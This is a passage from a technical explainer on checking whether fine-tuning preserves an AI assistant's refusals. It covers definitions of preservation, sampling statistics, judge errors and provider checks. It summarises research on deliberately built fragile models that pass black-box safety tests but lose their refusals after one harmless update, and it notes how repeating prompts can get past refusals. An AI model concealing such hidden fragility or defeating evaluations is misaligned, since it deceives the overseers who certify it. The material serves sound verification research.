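The two conditions can also contradict each other. If "Can I take it at two?" is both in B and in the neighbourhood around "Can I take two?", no model can satisfy both conditions, and every update will fail. The developer can check before training that no request appears both in B and among the requests to be refused. The pharmacy could then require, for example, that its assistant refuse at least 99.9% of dose-change requests and at most 2% of the questions in B, measured under greedy decoding with a fixed version of the judge model.

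## What it means for an update to preserve a refusal

Suppose the pharmacy has written its specification and then fine-tunes the assistant on leaflets for forty new medicines. The developers want to report that the update preserved the refusals. They could mean at least four things by that, and good evidence for one can be worthless as evidence for another.

Let θ be the parameters of the base model, θ′ those of the updated model, v(θ) the violation rate of the model with parameters θ, and ε the highest violation rate the specification allows. Let U be a set of permitted updates, for example all changes that move each parameter by at most 0.01.

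| Meaning of "preserve" | Condition |
|---|---|
| The updated model meets the specification | v(θ′) ≤ ε |
| No higher violation rate | v(θ′) ≤ v(θ) |
| No lost refusals | for every x in S, if D(x, f(x; θ)) = 1 then D(x, f(x; θ′)) = 1 |
| Guarantee in advance | v(θ + u) ≤ ε for every u in U |

Whether the updated model meets the specification depends only on that model, so the pharmacy could check it even after deleting the base model. Comparing violation rates and looking for lost refusals both require the base model as well. A guarantee made in advance covers models that nobody has trained yet.

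Suppose ε is 1%. If the update raises the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.9%, the assistant still meets the specification, although it now grants dose changes nine times as often. If the update lowers the rate from 5% to 4%, the assistant has improved but still doesn't meet the specification. When the pharmacy compares both models on the same requests under greedy decoding, an update that loses no refusals can't raise the violation rate, but an update can lose some refusals without raising the rate if it gains at least as many others.

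Developers who tolerate a small rise in the violation rate at each update should also compare each update with a fixed reference model. If each monthly update may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, the violation rate can rise by 1.2 points in a year even though every update passes.

### Equal violation rates can hide lost refusals

Say the pharmacy sends the same 1,000 dose-change messages to both models, and each refuses 980 of them.

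| | Updated model refuses | Updated model doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model refuses** | 965 | 15 |
| **Base model doesn't refuse** | 15 | 5 |

The violation rate is 2% both before and after the update, but the updated assistant gives a new dose in reply to 15 messages that the old one refused. It also refuses 15 messages that the old one answered with a new dose. If the first 15 are about blood thinners and the other 15 are about hay fever tablets, the update has made the assistant more dangerous.

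Engineers face the same problem when they replace one classifier with another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a sample that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all samples that are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) instead divides by the number of samples that the old model got right. For the pharmacy, the two definitions give almost the same rate, 1.5% of 1,000 messages and 1.53% of 980. The rates differ more when the base model refuses fewer messages. If it had refused only 200 and lost 15 of those refusals, the rates would be 1.5% and 7.5%, and the second better describes what happened to the refusals.

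A fine-tune can leave the overall refusal rate almost unchanged and still lose individual refusals. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared older and newer language models on ordinary tasks and found more negative flips (correct answers that became wrong) where the newer model was only slightly better overall. Those flips involved correct answers rather than refusals, but a developer would be tempted to skip the prompt-by-prompt comparison when the refusal rate barely changes.

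*RefusalBench* (2026) compares the actual refusals of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three of roughly 700 trials changed from refusal to answer and three changed from answer to refusal, and no prompt's majority result changed. Version 4.7 lost none of 4.6's refusals, so it meets the prompt-by-prompt condition on this set. But it also refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them harmless, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. A developer who checks only for lost refusals would approve that change, so the specification has to keep the second set of requests, B.

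### Comparing models that sample their answers

"Every prompt the base model refused" is a definite set only if the base model responds to each prompt the same way every time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the model's response changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. When a different model judged the responses, the figure was 27.3%.

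Under sampling, then, a model can fail a comparison with itself. If it refuses each of 1,000 prompts with probability 95%, two runs of the same model will show about 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 48, apparent losses without any update. The pharmacy can avoid this by fixing greedy decoding. If it needs to sample, it can compare probabilities instead. With q(x; θ) for the probability that the model refuses x, the condition becomes

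q(x; θ′) ≥ q(x; θ) − δ for every x in S

where δ is a small permitted loss on each prompt. Estimating q takes many answers per prompt, and deciding whether 15 lost refusals are more than chance is a matter for the statistics of paired samples.

### Proofs about two models

Unlike the other conditions, the condition that no refusal is lost is defined for all prompts without a list S, because the base model's refusals determine what the updated model must refuse. That would spare the pharmacy the hardest part of writing the specification. But the condition also preserves the base model's mistakes. If the old assistant wrongly refused "Can I take it at two?", an update that corrects this counts as a lost refusal. The pharmacy would at least have to exempt the requests in B, which would again require a list.

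Software can prove some relational properties over a whole region of inputs, at least for simple networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) compares two closely related networks that should produce the same output on every input. Tools designed for one network do this badly because they bound each network's output separately. The ones that the ReluDiff team investigated struggled to verify that two identical networks were the same. If a tool shows only that each network's output lies between 0 and 1, it can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, although the true difference is zero. ReluDiff uses the two networks' similar structure. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the approximations for feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass numbers through successive layers and replace negative values with zero.

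A bound on the difference between the base and updated models could prove that the update preserves refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever some score exceeds a threshold, the base model's score is at least 0.3 above the threshold for every input in a region, and a tool proves that the update changes the score by at most 0.2 there. Then the updated model refuses every input in the region. But tools that prove such bounds handle much simpler networks than the transformers behind language models. Fine-tuning also usually aims to change some answers a lot, so the bound is useful only if it applies to refusals rather than the whole output.

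### Testing the base model before an update

The pharmacy would benefit most from a guarantee in advance that fine-tuning will preserve the refusals, because it could then fine-tune every month without rechecking them. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper, that black-box tests of the base model can't provide this guarantee, however thorough they are.

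Their definitions start from a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), each a request with an answer the model must not give. The set may be infinite, so it could include every possible answer that states a new dose. A model f is statically aligned to O if

f(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

Let V be the data for an update, and let θ₊ be the parameters after one step of gradient descent on V with step size α. The model is V-robust if the model with parameters θ₊ still avoids every pair in O, for every α ≥ 0. Robustness to a single step is a very weak requirement, and a model that fails it is unlikely to avoid every pair in O after a longer fine-tune.

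According to their theorem, under mild conditions, static alignment doesn't imply V-robustness for any non-empty O and V, even if V is entirely harmless. No black-box test of the base model can certify V-robustness either, even with unlimited queries, because many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function. A black-box test measures only that function, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters, and it changes them differently for each setting.

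### One function with two sets of weights

Two weights are enough to show this. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, and fine-tune on a single example, x = 1 with target 2, using half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w₂w₁ − 2)²

The gradients are (w₂w₁ − 2)w₂ for w₁ and (w₂w₁ − 2)w₁ for w₂. If the current output is 1, the bracket equals −1, so a step of size 0.1 adds 0.1w₂ to w₁ and 0.1w₁ to w₂.

| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
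|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 1.1, 1.1 | 10.01, 1.1 |
| Output after | 1.21 | 11.011 |

Before the step, both models return x for every input x, so no test can distinguish them. After the step, the balanced model's output moves slightly towards the target of 2, while the lopsided model's output overshoots it and reaches 11.011. If 11.011 is the forbidden output, the same harmless training example makes only the lopsided model violate its specification.

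For any weights whose product is 1, the output after a step of size α is

f₊(1) = 1 + α(w₁² + w₂²) + α²

With α = 0.1, someone can choose weights that produce any output of at least 1.21. No choice produces less, because the sum of squares is smallest when both weights are 1 (or both −1). Any developer would notice that the lopsided model's loss on its own training example rises from 0.5 to about 40.6.

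Matrices remove the restriction to larger outputs. Bakman and colleagues treat the end of a network as two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and pick an invertible matrix A:

W₁′ = AW₁ and W₂′ = W₂A⁻¹

The product W₂A⁻¹AW₁ equals W₂W₁, so the function is unchanged. With at least two hidden dimensions, A can stretch the layer by different amounts in different directions, and a suitable stretch can raise or lower the output after the update. Given a step size, a forbidden input x₀ and any target number τ, some matrix A makes the model return exactly τ at x₀ after one step on V.

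The formal version applies to a network that outputs a single number and is trained with squared loss, where the update changes only the last two linear layers. It also assumes that the model makes some error on V, that x₀ isn't orthogonal to the error-weighted sum of the training inputs, and that W₁ doesn't map x₀ and that sum onto one line. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden pairs in a network with a hidden layer of width h, so a layer 4,096 wide could conceal 4,095.

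A black-box test that approves the balanced model must also approve the lopsided one, because their answers are identical. A sound black-box test for robustness would therefore have to reject both.

The definition's requirement that the model survive every step size is too strict to be practical. The balanced model also reaches 11.011 at a step size of about 2.32, so it isn't literally robust either. Comparing the two models is informative because both take the same step, and the formal theorem fixes the step size.

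Limited testing can also miss failures simply because they are rare. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave badly only in contexts that are rare during evaluation. If such a context appears once in 10,000 prompts, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A larger random sample will eventually find it, but no number of tests will reveal the lopsided weights, because a model with those weights isn't misbehaving anywhere yet.

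### The same effect in real transformers

A language model returns probabilities for tokens, usually trains with a loss other than squared error, and often updates every layer. Bakman and colleagues expect their construction to extend to other smooth losses, but they proved it only for squared error. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence that the underlying effect occurs in transformers. A transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, use a query matrix and a key matrix only through their product. Multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8 therefore leaves every prediction the same.

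Kim made this edit to GPT-2 774M, an older language model, and fine-tuned it for 200 steps on encyclopedia text. Before training, the edited and original models had the same most probable token at all 16,384 test positions. After training, the edited model differed from a reference copy with balanced matrices at 7.3% of positions, while the unedited model differed at 0.65%. This was one run with an exaggerated edit, and Kim measured next-token predictions rather than refusals. Kim also proves that no standard optimiser, including AdamW, which is common in fine-tuning, keeps two such copies equivalent when both are trained at the same learning rate.

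### Language models that fail after one harmless step

Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They tested each before and after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. They measured safety with AdvBench and HarmfulQA, which consist of harmful requests, and Aegis2.0, which also includes harmless ones. Llama Guard classified each answer as safe or unsafe. They tested honesty with trivia questions and privacy with facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

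| Test | Fragile Llama, before | After | Fragile Mistral, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, safe answers | 95.4% | 8.5% | 94.8% | 4.4% |
| HarmfulQA, safe answers | 94.7% | 42.7% | 97.5% | 46.0% |
| Aegis2.0, safe answers | 92.9% | 54.3% | 95.4% | 54.2% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 61.4% | 12.6% |
| Forgotten facts, score for revealing them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Results of Bakman and colleagues for one step of size 0.0001 on harmless data.*

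The same step barely affected the unmodified models. On the three safety tests, Llama's share of safe answers fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and Mistral's by at most 4.3. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, found the same contrast. On its scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the fragile Llama's average score on AdvBench rose from 1.26 to 4.65.

The failure didn't depend on the exact 32 examples. Other Alpaca examples left the fragile Llama with 9.4% safe answers on AdvBench, and examples from Dolly left it with 22.3%. One step on school mathematics did little damage, leaving 92.3% safe answers. But in fragile models built for a step ten times larger, a mathematics update did cause damage, raising the Llama version's average harmfulness on AdvBench to 4.85. Longer training repaired only part of the damage. After 200 steps on Alpaca examples that the team hadn't used to build the model, 31.7%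 of answers were safe.

To study the effect of scale, the team had Llama-3.2-3B conceal random sequences that it would reproduce only after the update. A sequence counted if its probability was at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 afterwards. The number of sequences the model could conceal grew roughly in line with the rank of its LoRA adapter, which ranged from 2 to 16. This agrees with the second theorem but is weaker support than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that capacity increases with model scale, but the team varied the number of trainable parameters in one 3-billion-parameter model and didn't compare models of different sizes.

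The experiments also don't fully match the proof. The fragile language models score slightly differently from the originals before the update, so they don't compute exactly the same function, and a sufficiently thorough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues accept this but answer that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to behave well on any fixed benchmark. This reply is convincing for public benchmarks but weaker for tests the builder has never seen.

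### Whether such models arise by accident

The results so far concern models that were deliberately made fragile. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility arises naturally, and don't claim that it is common in standard training. Their unmodified models provide some evidence that it doesn't arise naturally, at least for small steps. With a step size of 0.0001, the most that either model lost on any of the three safety tests, after a step on any of the four update sets, was 6.6 points (Mistral on AdvBench, after a step on school mathematics). With a step ten times larger, Llama held up, but one step on Dolly raised the unmodified Mistral's average harmfulness on AdvBench from 1.62 to 4.24. Bakman and colleagues describe Mistral's failure at this step size as degenerate, so the step may have been too large for the model.

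Milder imbalances seem more likely. Kim found that the norms of the query and key matrices in Pythia 410M, an open research model, drifted apart during pretraining by a factor of up to about 6 in the deeper layers. In Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4% of each other. In the example with two weights, a ratio of 6 would give an output of 1.63 after one step instead of 1.21, a clear difference but far from 11. Kim didn't measure whether the natural imbalance affects performance.

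*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) theorizes that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can damage safety gradually. Even if the first steps are perpendicular to the directions in parameter space that affect safety, later steps can drift into those directions. The paper proves that safety must then degrade, but only for models and tasks that meet three structural conditions. The theory is consistent with the safety losses that many researchers have measured after ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not show that one harmless step will ruin an ordinary model.

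The practical risk therefore depends on where the base model came from. A company that trained its own assistant and fine-tunes it in small steps has little reason to expect a small update to remove a refusal, but a pharmacy that downloads a model from a stranger can't rule this out by asking the model questions.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem applies only to black-box tests of the base model. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to consider the weights, the update rule or the updated model's behaviour.

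Anyone who can read the weights 10 and 0.1 can calculate the 11.011 before training starts. They can also remove the problem by rescaling each pair of matrices to equal norms before fine-tuning, as Kim did, after which the original and edited copies of GPT-2 trained identically. In the two-weight example, this turns (10, 0.1) into (1, 1). Rescaling undoes a single scaling factor but not an arbitrary matrix A. For two adjacent linear layers, a developer could instead multiply the matrices together and split the product again by a fixed rule, which erases A. Neither method would necessarily repair the fragile language models, because their fragility came from training and not from a change of scale.

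Inspecting a network's gradients can also mislead, because rescaling of this kind changes which parts appear most important when ranked by gradient size (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). In 66 comparisons on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three attention heads before and after rescaling was one in three. A developer who uses gradient sizes to locate "the parameters responsible for refusals" might find different ones in two networks that compute the same function.

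Restricting the update can give a guarantee in advance, but only if the weights are known. Suppose no weight may change by more than 0.01. Starting from weights (10, 0.1), the largest output the model can reach is 10.01 × 0.11, or about 1.10, whatever the training set. Starting from (1000, 0.001), which also gives an initial output of 1, the model can reach 1000.01 × 0.011, or about 11, under the same limit. An update procedure that comes with a guarantee in advance is called a safe update mechanism.

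The pharmacy can also test the model after the update. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the lopsided model then outputs 11.011 on the first query. But passing this test is no evidence about the next update, since the updated model may also be highly sensitive to small parameter changes. The pharmacy would have to test again after every update.

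## Testing each updated model on a sample of prompts

After fine-tuning the assistant on the new leaflets, the pharmacy can send the updated model a sample of dose-change requests and count the answers that don't refuse. Developers usually check refusals this way because the test doesn't require access to the weights and works on a model of any size. The pharmacy can use the count to calculate an upper limit on the violation rate, but this limit holds only under assumptions about the prompts, the detector, the choice of update and the decoding.

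### Calculating the limit

Suppose the pharmacy draws n requests independently from its distribution Q, gets one answer to each and finds k violations. If the true violation rate is v, then

Pr[at most k violations] = Σ C(n, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of v at which this probability equals δ, the risk of error that the pharmacy accepts. With no violations, only the term (1 − v)ⁿ remains, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). To support a violation rate of at most ε, the pharmacy therefore needs

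n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this gives 2,994.2, so 2,995 prompts without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. The 95% means that a model with a true rate above 0.1% passes the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% probability of being acceptable.

A good model can also fail a test that allows no violations. A model that violates the specification on only 0.01% of requests has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 prompts. A larger test that allows a few violations is less likely to reject such a model.

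| Violations allowed | Prompts needed | Chance that a model with a 0.01% violation rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

*Tests that support a violation rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.*

The pharmacy has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it is willing to add 1,747 prompts to reach the second row after finding one violation in the first 2,995, a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

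Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit. If v̂ is the observed average, then with probability at least 1 − δ

v ≤ v̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 2,995 prompts without a violation, this limit is 2.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million prompts. The limit is so loose because it uses a margin large enough for rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. But it works for any score between 0 and 1, such as a judge's graded rating of harm, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound requires a yes or no for each answer.

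### Twenty updates

The pharmacy plans many updates, and each test is another chance to approve a bad one. Suppose it tests 20 updates, each on a fresh sample of 2,995 prompts, and all 20 have a true violation rate of 0.1%. Each update has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The usual correction relies on the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances. The pharmacy splits its 5% equally among the updates, so δ = 0.25% for each, and each update must then pass 5,989 prompts without a violation. This is only about twice the number for a single update, because the number of prompts depends on the logarithm of δ. With 1,000 updates, each would need 9,899 prompts.

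If the pharmacy doesn't know how many updates it will make, it can allow a risk of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) for update number t. These risks never add up to more than 5%, but the twentieth update needs 9,032 prompts. The stricter tests also reject more good models. A model with a 0.01% violation rate has only a 55% chance of answering 5,989 prompts without a violation.

### Comparing changed answers

To find out whether the update made refusals worse, the pharmacy can send the same prompts to both models. Suppose it sends 1,000.

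| | Updated model refuses | Updated model doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model refuses** | 968 | 12 |
| **Base model doesn't refuse** | 2 | 18 |

The violation rate rises from 2% to 3%. A standard test that treats these as rates from two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. Many developers would conclude that nothing had changed.

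McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts on which the models differ. If the two violation rates were equal, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gained refusal as a lost one, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

The paired test detects the regression because it removes the variation between prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and comparing separate rates treats that variation as noise.

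McNemar's test can still miss lost refusals, because it compares losses with gains. If the update loses 15 refusals and gains 15, the test shows no difference. It can also miss losses when few answers change. If only four change, and all four are lost refusals, the p-value is 0.125. A high p-value is therefore poor evidence that an update preserved the refusals.

The pharmacy can instead apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the lost refusals. With 15 losses in 1,000 prompts, the true share of requests that lose their refusal is at most about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The violation rate can't rise by more than this share, so if 2,995 prompts show no lost refusal, the rate has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points, at the same confidence. When the models sample their answers, chance produces both losses and gains, so McNemar's test still works, but the count of losses includes refusals that the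 update didn't affect.

### Whether the prompts represent real requests

The formulas assume that the pharmacy draws prompts independently from the distribution it cares about. Suppose it collects 599 customer messages and has a program write four paraphrases of each, for a total of 2,995 prompts. If the model treats every version of a message alike, the test contains only 599 independent observations, and a test with no failures supports a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

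Real requests also change. If no kind of request becomes more than r times as common as in Q, the violation rate can't exceed r times the old limit, so a threefold increase in questions about blood thinners could raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.3%. But customers will now ask about the forty new medicines, which last year's messages may never mention. The old sample gives no limit for those requests, so the pharmacy has to add prompts about them before it tests the update.

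Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the pharmacy's own requests, because they can give conflicting results for the same model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly harmful prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

### Violations that the detector hides

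The calculation also assumes an error-free detector. Suppose the pharmacy knows that its detector wrongly labels up to 1% of all answers as refusals. An updated model that violates the specification on 0.5% of requests could then get a perfect score, because the detector might mislabel every violation. In a test of 2,995 prompts, the model would have answered about 15 customers' requests with a new dose, but the report would show no violations. The pharmacy can claim only that the violation rate is at most 1.1%, which is 0.1% from the test plus 1% from the detector.

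This is the worst case. If a detector missed one violation in 100 at random, it would hardly matter, since the measured rate would be 0.495% instead of 0.5%. But a detector's errors tend to cluster on particular phrasings, such as an apology followed by a new dose, and fine-tuning can make one of those phrasings common.

Current judge models probably make too many errors to support a limit of 0.1%. In *The Instability of Safety*, two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers from two smaller models. Haiku marked 940 answers as full compliance that the Llama judge marked as refusals, while the reverse happened six times. The paper has no human labels to show which judge was correct, but the 940 answers are 2.7% of the total, 27 times the rate the pharmacy hopes to rule out.

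Human reviewers could check the detector, but to show that its rate of false refusal labels is at most 0.1%, they would have to check another 2,995 answers and find no mistakes by the detector. Labelling that many answers would be enough to run the whole test without a detector.

Judges also make errors that can cause good models to be rejected. Llama Guard marked one-letter replies as unsafe, which probably explains much of the rise in Qwen3-4B's answers judged harmful after training on multiple-choice science questions. In the most accurate version, the rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla's team recommends always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, to reveal such replies.

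### Using the test to choose the update

If the pharmacy trains 20 versions with different settings, tests them all on the same prompts and releases the one with the fewest violations, that version may have done best only by luck. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this, as it does for 20 successive updates, if the pharmacy settles on the list of versions before it sees any results.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applies this correction to the related decision of when a model should answer a question itself and when it should pass the question to a person. Shen uses 200 questions to choose the confidence level above which a model may answer, and divides δ by the number of levels considered. No model qualifies for a limit of 10% errors, although the best one got only 8.2% of the science test questions wrong. The sample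 is too small to support that limit, since even without the correction, 16 errors in 200 questions support a limit of only about 12%.

Dividing δ in this way does not help if the pharmacy reads the failed prompts and adds them to the training data with proper refusals. The next version may learn to refuse those exact messages and still comply with similar ones, so the pharmacy needs new test prompts. It can reuse a test set from month to month only if earlier results do not influence later training.

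### Decoding settings and repeated runs

A test result at one decoding setting doesn't guarantee the same result at another. In Howard and colleagues' tests of seven models, sampling at temperature 2.0 preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding. If customers can change the temperature, the pharmacy has to test each setting and divide δ among the settings. Fraser and colleagues also recommend assessing safety at all the generation settings available to the user.

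Answers also vary between runs at the same setting. *The Instability of Safety* reports this variation separately for each temperature, with five runs per prompt on each of four models.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

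*Share of prompts whose label changed at least once in five runs at the same temperature.*

Labels change even at temperature 0, probably in part because tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change which token is most probable. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's answers were identical, probably in part because the judge sampled its output.

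Some of the instability also comes from using three labels instead of two. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and 17.8% if it counts as compliance. The changes were most common where the rule is unclear. For Llama, 89% of copyright requests had substantially unstable labels, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A narrow rule about doses may therefore give steadier results, though nobody has tested that.

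For Llama, a single run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the single run is one of the five.

A test with one answer per prompt is still valid. The violation rate is an average over both the prompts and the model's random choices, so the Clopper-Pearson bound already accounts for both. If the pharmacy can collect 2,995 answers, it learns more about the average from 2,995 different prompts than from 599 prompts with five answers each. It needs repeated answers when it wants to know which particular refusals the model has lost.

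Averages can be fairly stable even when individual answers aren't. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents under attack, ran the same 60 cases three times, and the overall rate of successful attacks changed little. The number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of its 30 risk categories, though this is limited evidence of stability because the categories average only two cases each. Fraser and colleagues found that results over five runs varied more for fine-tuned models than for the models they started from, enough that a lucky run could change a researcher's conclusion. A developer comparing two updates should therefore report a margin of error as well as the two rates.

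### Prompts chosen by an adversary

A random sample of last year's records doesn't represent the messages of someone trying to get a larger dose. Suppose customers are equally likely to send any of a million messages, and the assistant grants the request in 1,000 of them. Its violation rate is 0.1%, which the pharmacy may consider acceptable, but an adversary needs to find only one of those 1,000 messages. An adversary who tries messages at random has a 63% chance of finding one within 1,000 attempts, and one who learns from each refusal can search much faster.

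Users may not need to reword a prompt to get past a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, 454 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of them, a user who kept repeating the prompt would expect to succeed within about two attempts.

Developers can test attacks separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the share of evaluated answers that are unsafe, first for ordinary harmful prompts and then for the same prompts after an attack has modified them. The second share is called the attack success rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound can apply to that rate too, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. Even a perfect result puts no numerical limit on the chance that a newly invented attack will succeed.

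### What providers check before deployment

OpenAI and Microsoft both document automatic tests of the models that customers fine-tune on their services. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company assesses each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, threatening hate speech and sexual content involving minors. If more examples in a category fail than its preset threshold allows, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

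The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of examples, so a customer can't infer an upper limit on the violation rate from a pass. Showing that the rate is at most 1% in every category, with 95% confidence for all 13 together, would take 554 examples per category with no failures, or 7,202 in total.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks that Microsoft runs before and after customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, the service scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and checks the answers for the same kinds of harm. If harmful answers exceed an "acceptable rate", which the document doesn't specify, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't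 change the thresholds, and the service records only whether the model is deployable.

Microsoft uses language models to assign the scores in its check, according to its documentation for risk and safety evaluators, so detector errors are probably a problem here too. Both companies describe limits on the updated model's failures, but neither describes comparing it with the base model prompt by prompt, so an assistant could lose many refusals and still pass.

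Customers' posts on OpenAI's developer forum add details that OpenAI's guide doesn't confirm. A log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows a check called "refusals_v3" running after the service has created the model, then retrying because of internal errors. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model failed after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same random seed and settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. A pass or fail can therefore reflect a change in the provider's system as well as in the model.

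OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations too, but doing so can get their accounts flagged. When Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's ten questions on promoting political beliefs. They finished the study without those questions.

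OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. Its *Deprecations* page states that new customers lost access on May 7, 2026, and that remaining customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers gets no such check from a provider, so it has to run the tests itself.

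## Model checking the answers of an updated model

A sample of 2,995 answers shows only what the updated assistant said in those answers. A pharmacy that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can also read the probability of every possible next token. It can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the assistant is to state a new dose, including in answers that no test has produced. Model checking, a method engineers use on hardware and software, does this systematically.

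### Text generation as a Markov chain

Model checking starts with a system described as states and transitions, and a property written as a formula. An algorithm then decides whether the formula holds for the system. For example, a medicine cabinet can be locked, unlocked or open. The algorithm follows every transition and checks whether the cabinet can go straight from locked to open. If a design fault makes this possible, the algorithm returns the sequence of steps that leads to it.

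In a discrete-time Markov chain, each transition has a probability, and the probabilities of all transitions out of a state add up to 1. Text generation is such a chain, where each state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Each possible next token leads to a new state with the probability the model gives that token. The text only gets longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state and has the shape of a tree. If answers have a maximum length, the tree is finite.

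Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, adds probabilities to temporal operators such as F ("at some step from now on"). For a customer who asks to change one tablet a day to two, the pharmacy could require

P≤0.001 [F new dose]

The formula means that the probability of the assistant ever stating a dose different from the label's is at most 0.1%. Replacing P≤0.001 with P=? makes the model checker compute the probability itself.

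Suppose, for simplicity, that the model generates whole phrases instead of tokens, and that the pharmacy explores only the likeliest ones.

| First phrase | Second phrase | Probability of both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't (90%) | change your dose. (95%) | 85.5% | no new dose |
| I can't (90%) | advise it, but two is fine. (2%) | 1.8% | new dose |
| I can't (90%) | anything else (3%) | 2.7% | unknown |
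| Sure, (6%) | take two. (80%) | 4.8% | new dose |
| Sure, (6%) | if your doctor agrees. (15%) | 0.9% | no new dose |
| Sure, (6%) | anything else (5%) | 0.3% | unknown |
| Anything else (4%) | – | 4.0% | unknown |

The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree. An answer that states a new dose has the value 1, and every other ending has the value 0. Each earlier state gets the average of the values that follow it, weighted by probability. "I can't" therefore gets 0.02, "Sure," gets 0.8, and the prompt gets 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.066. The assistant states a new dose at least 6.6% of the time, so it violates the formula. Greedy decoding would not reveal this violation, because it would always produce "I can't change your dose".

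### LLMCHECKER

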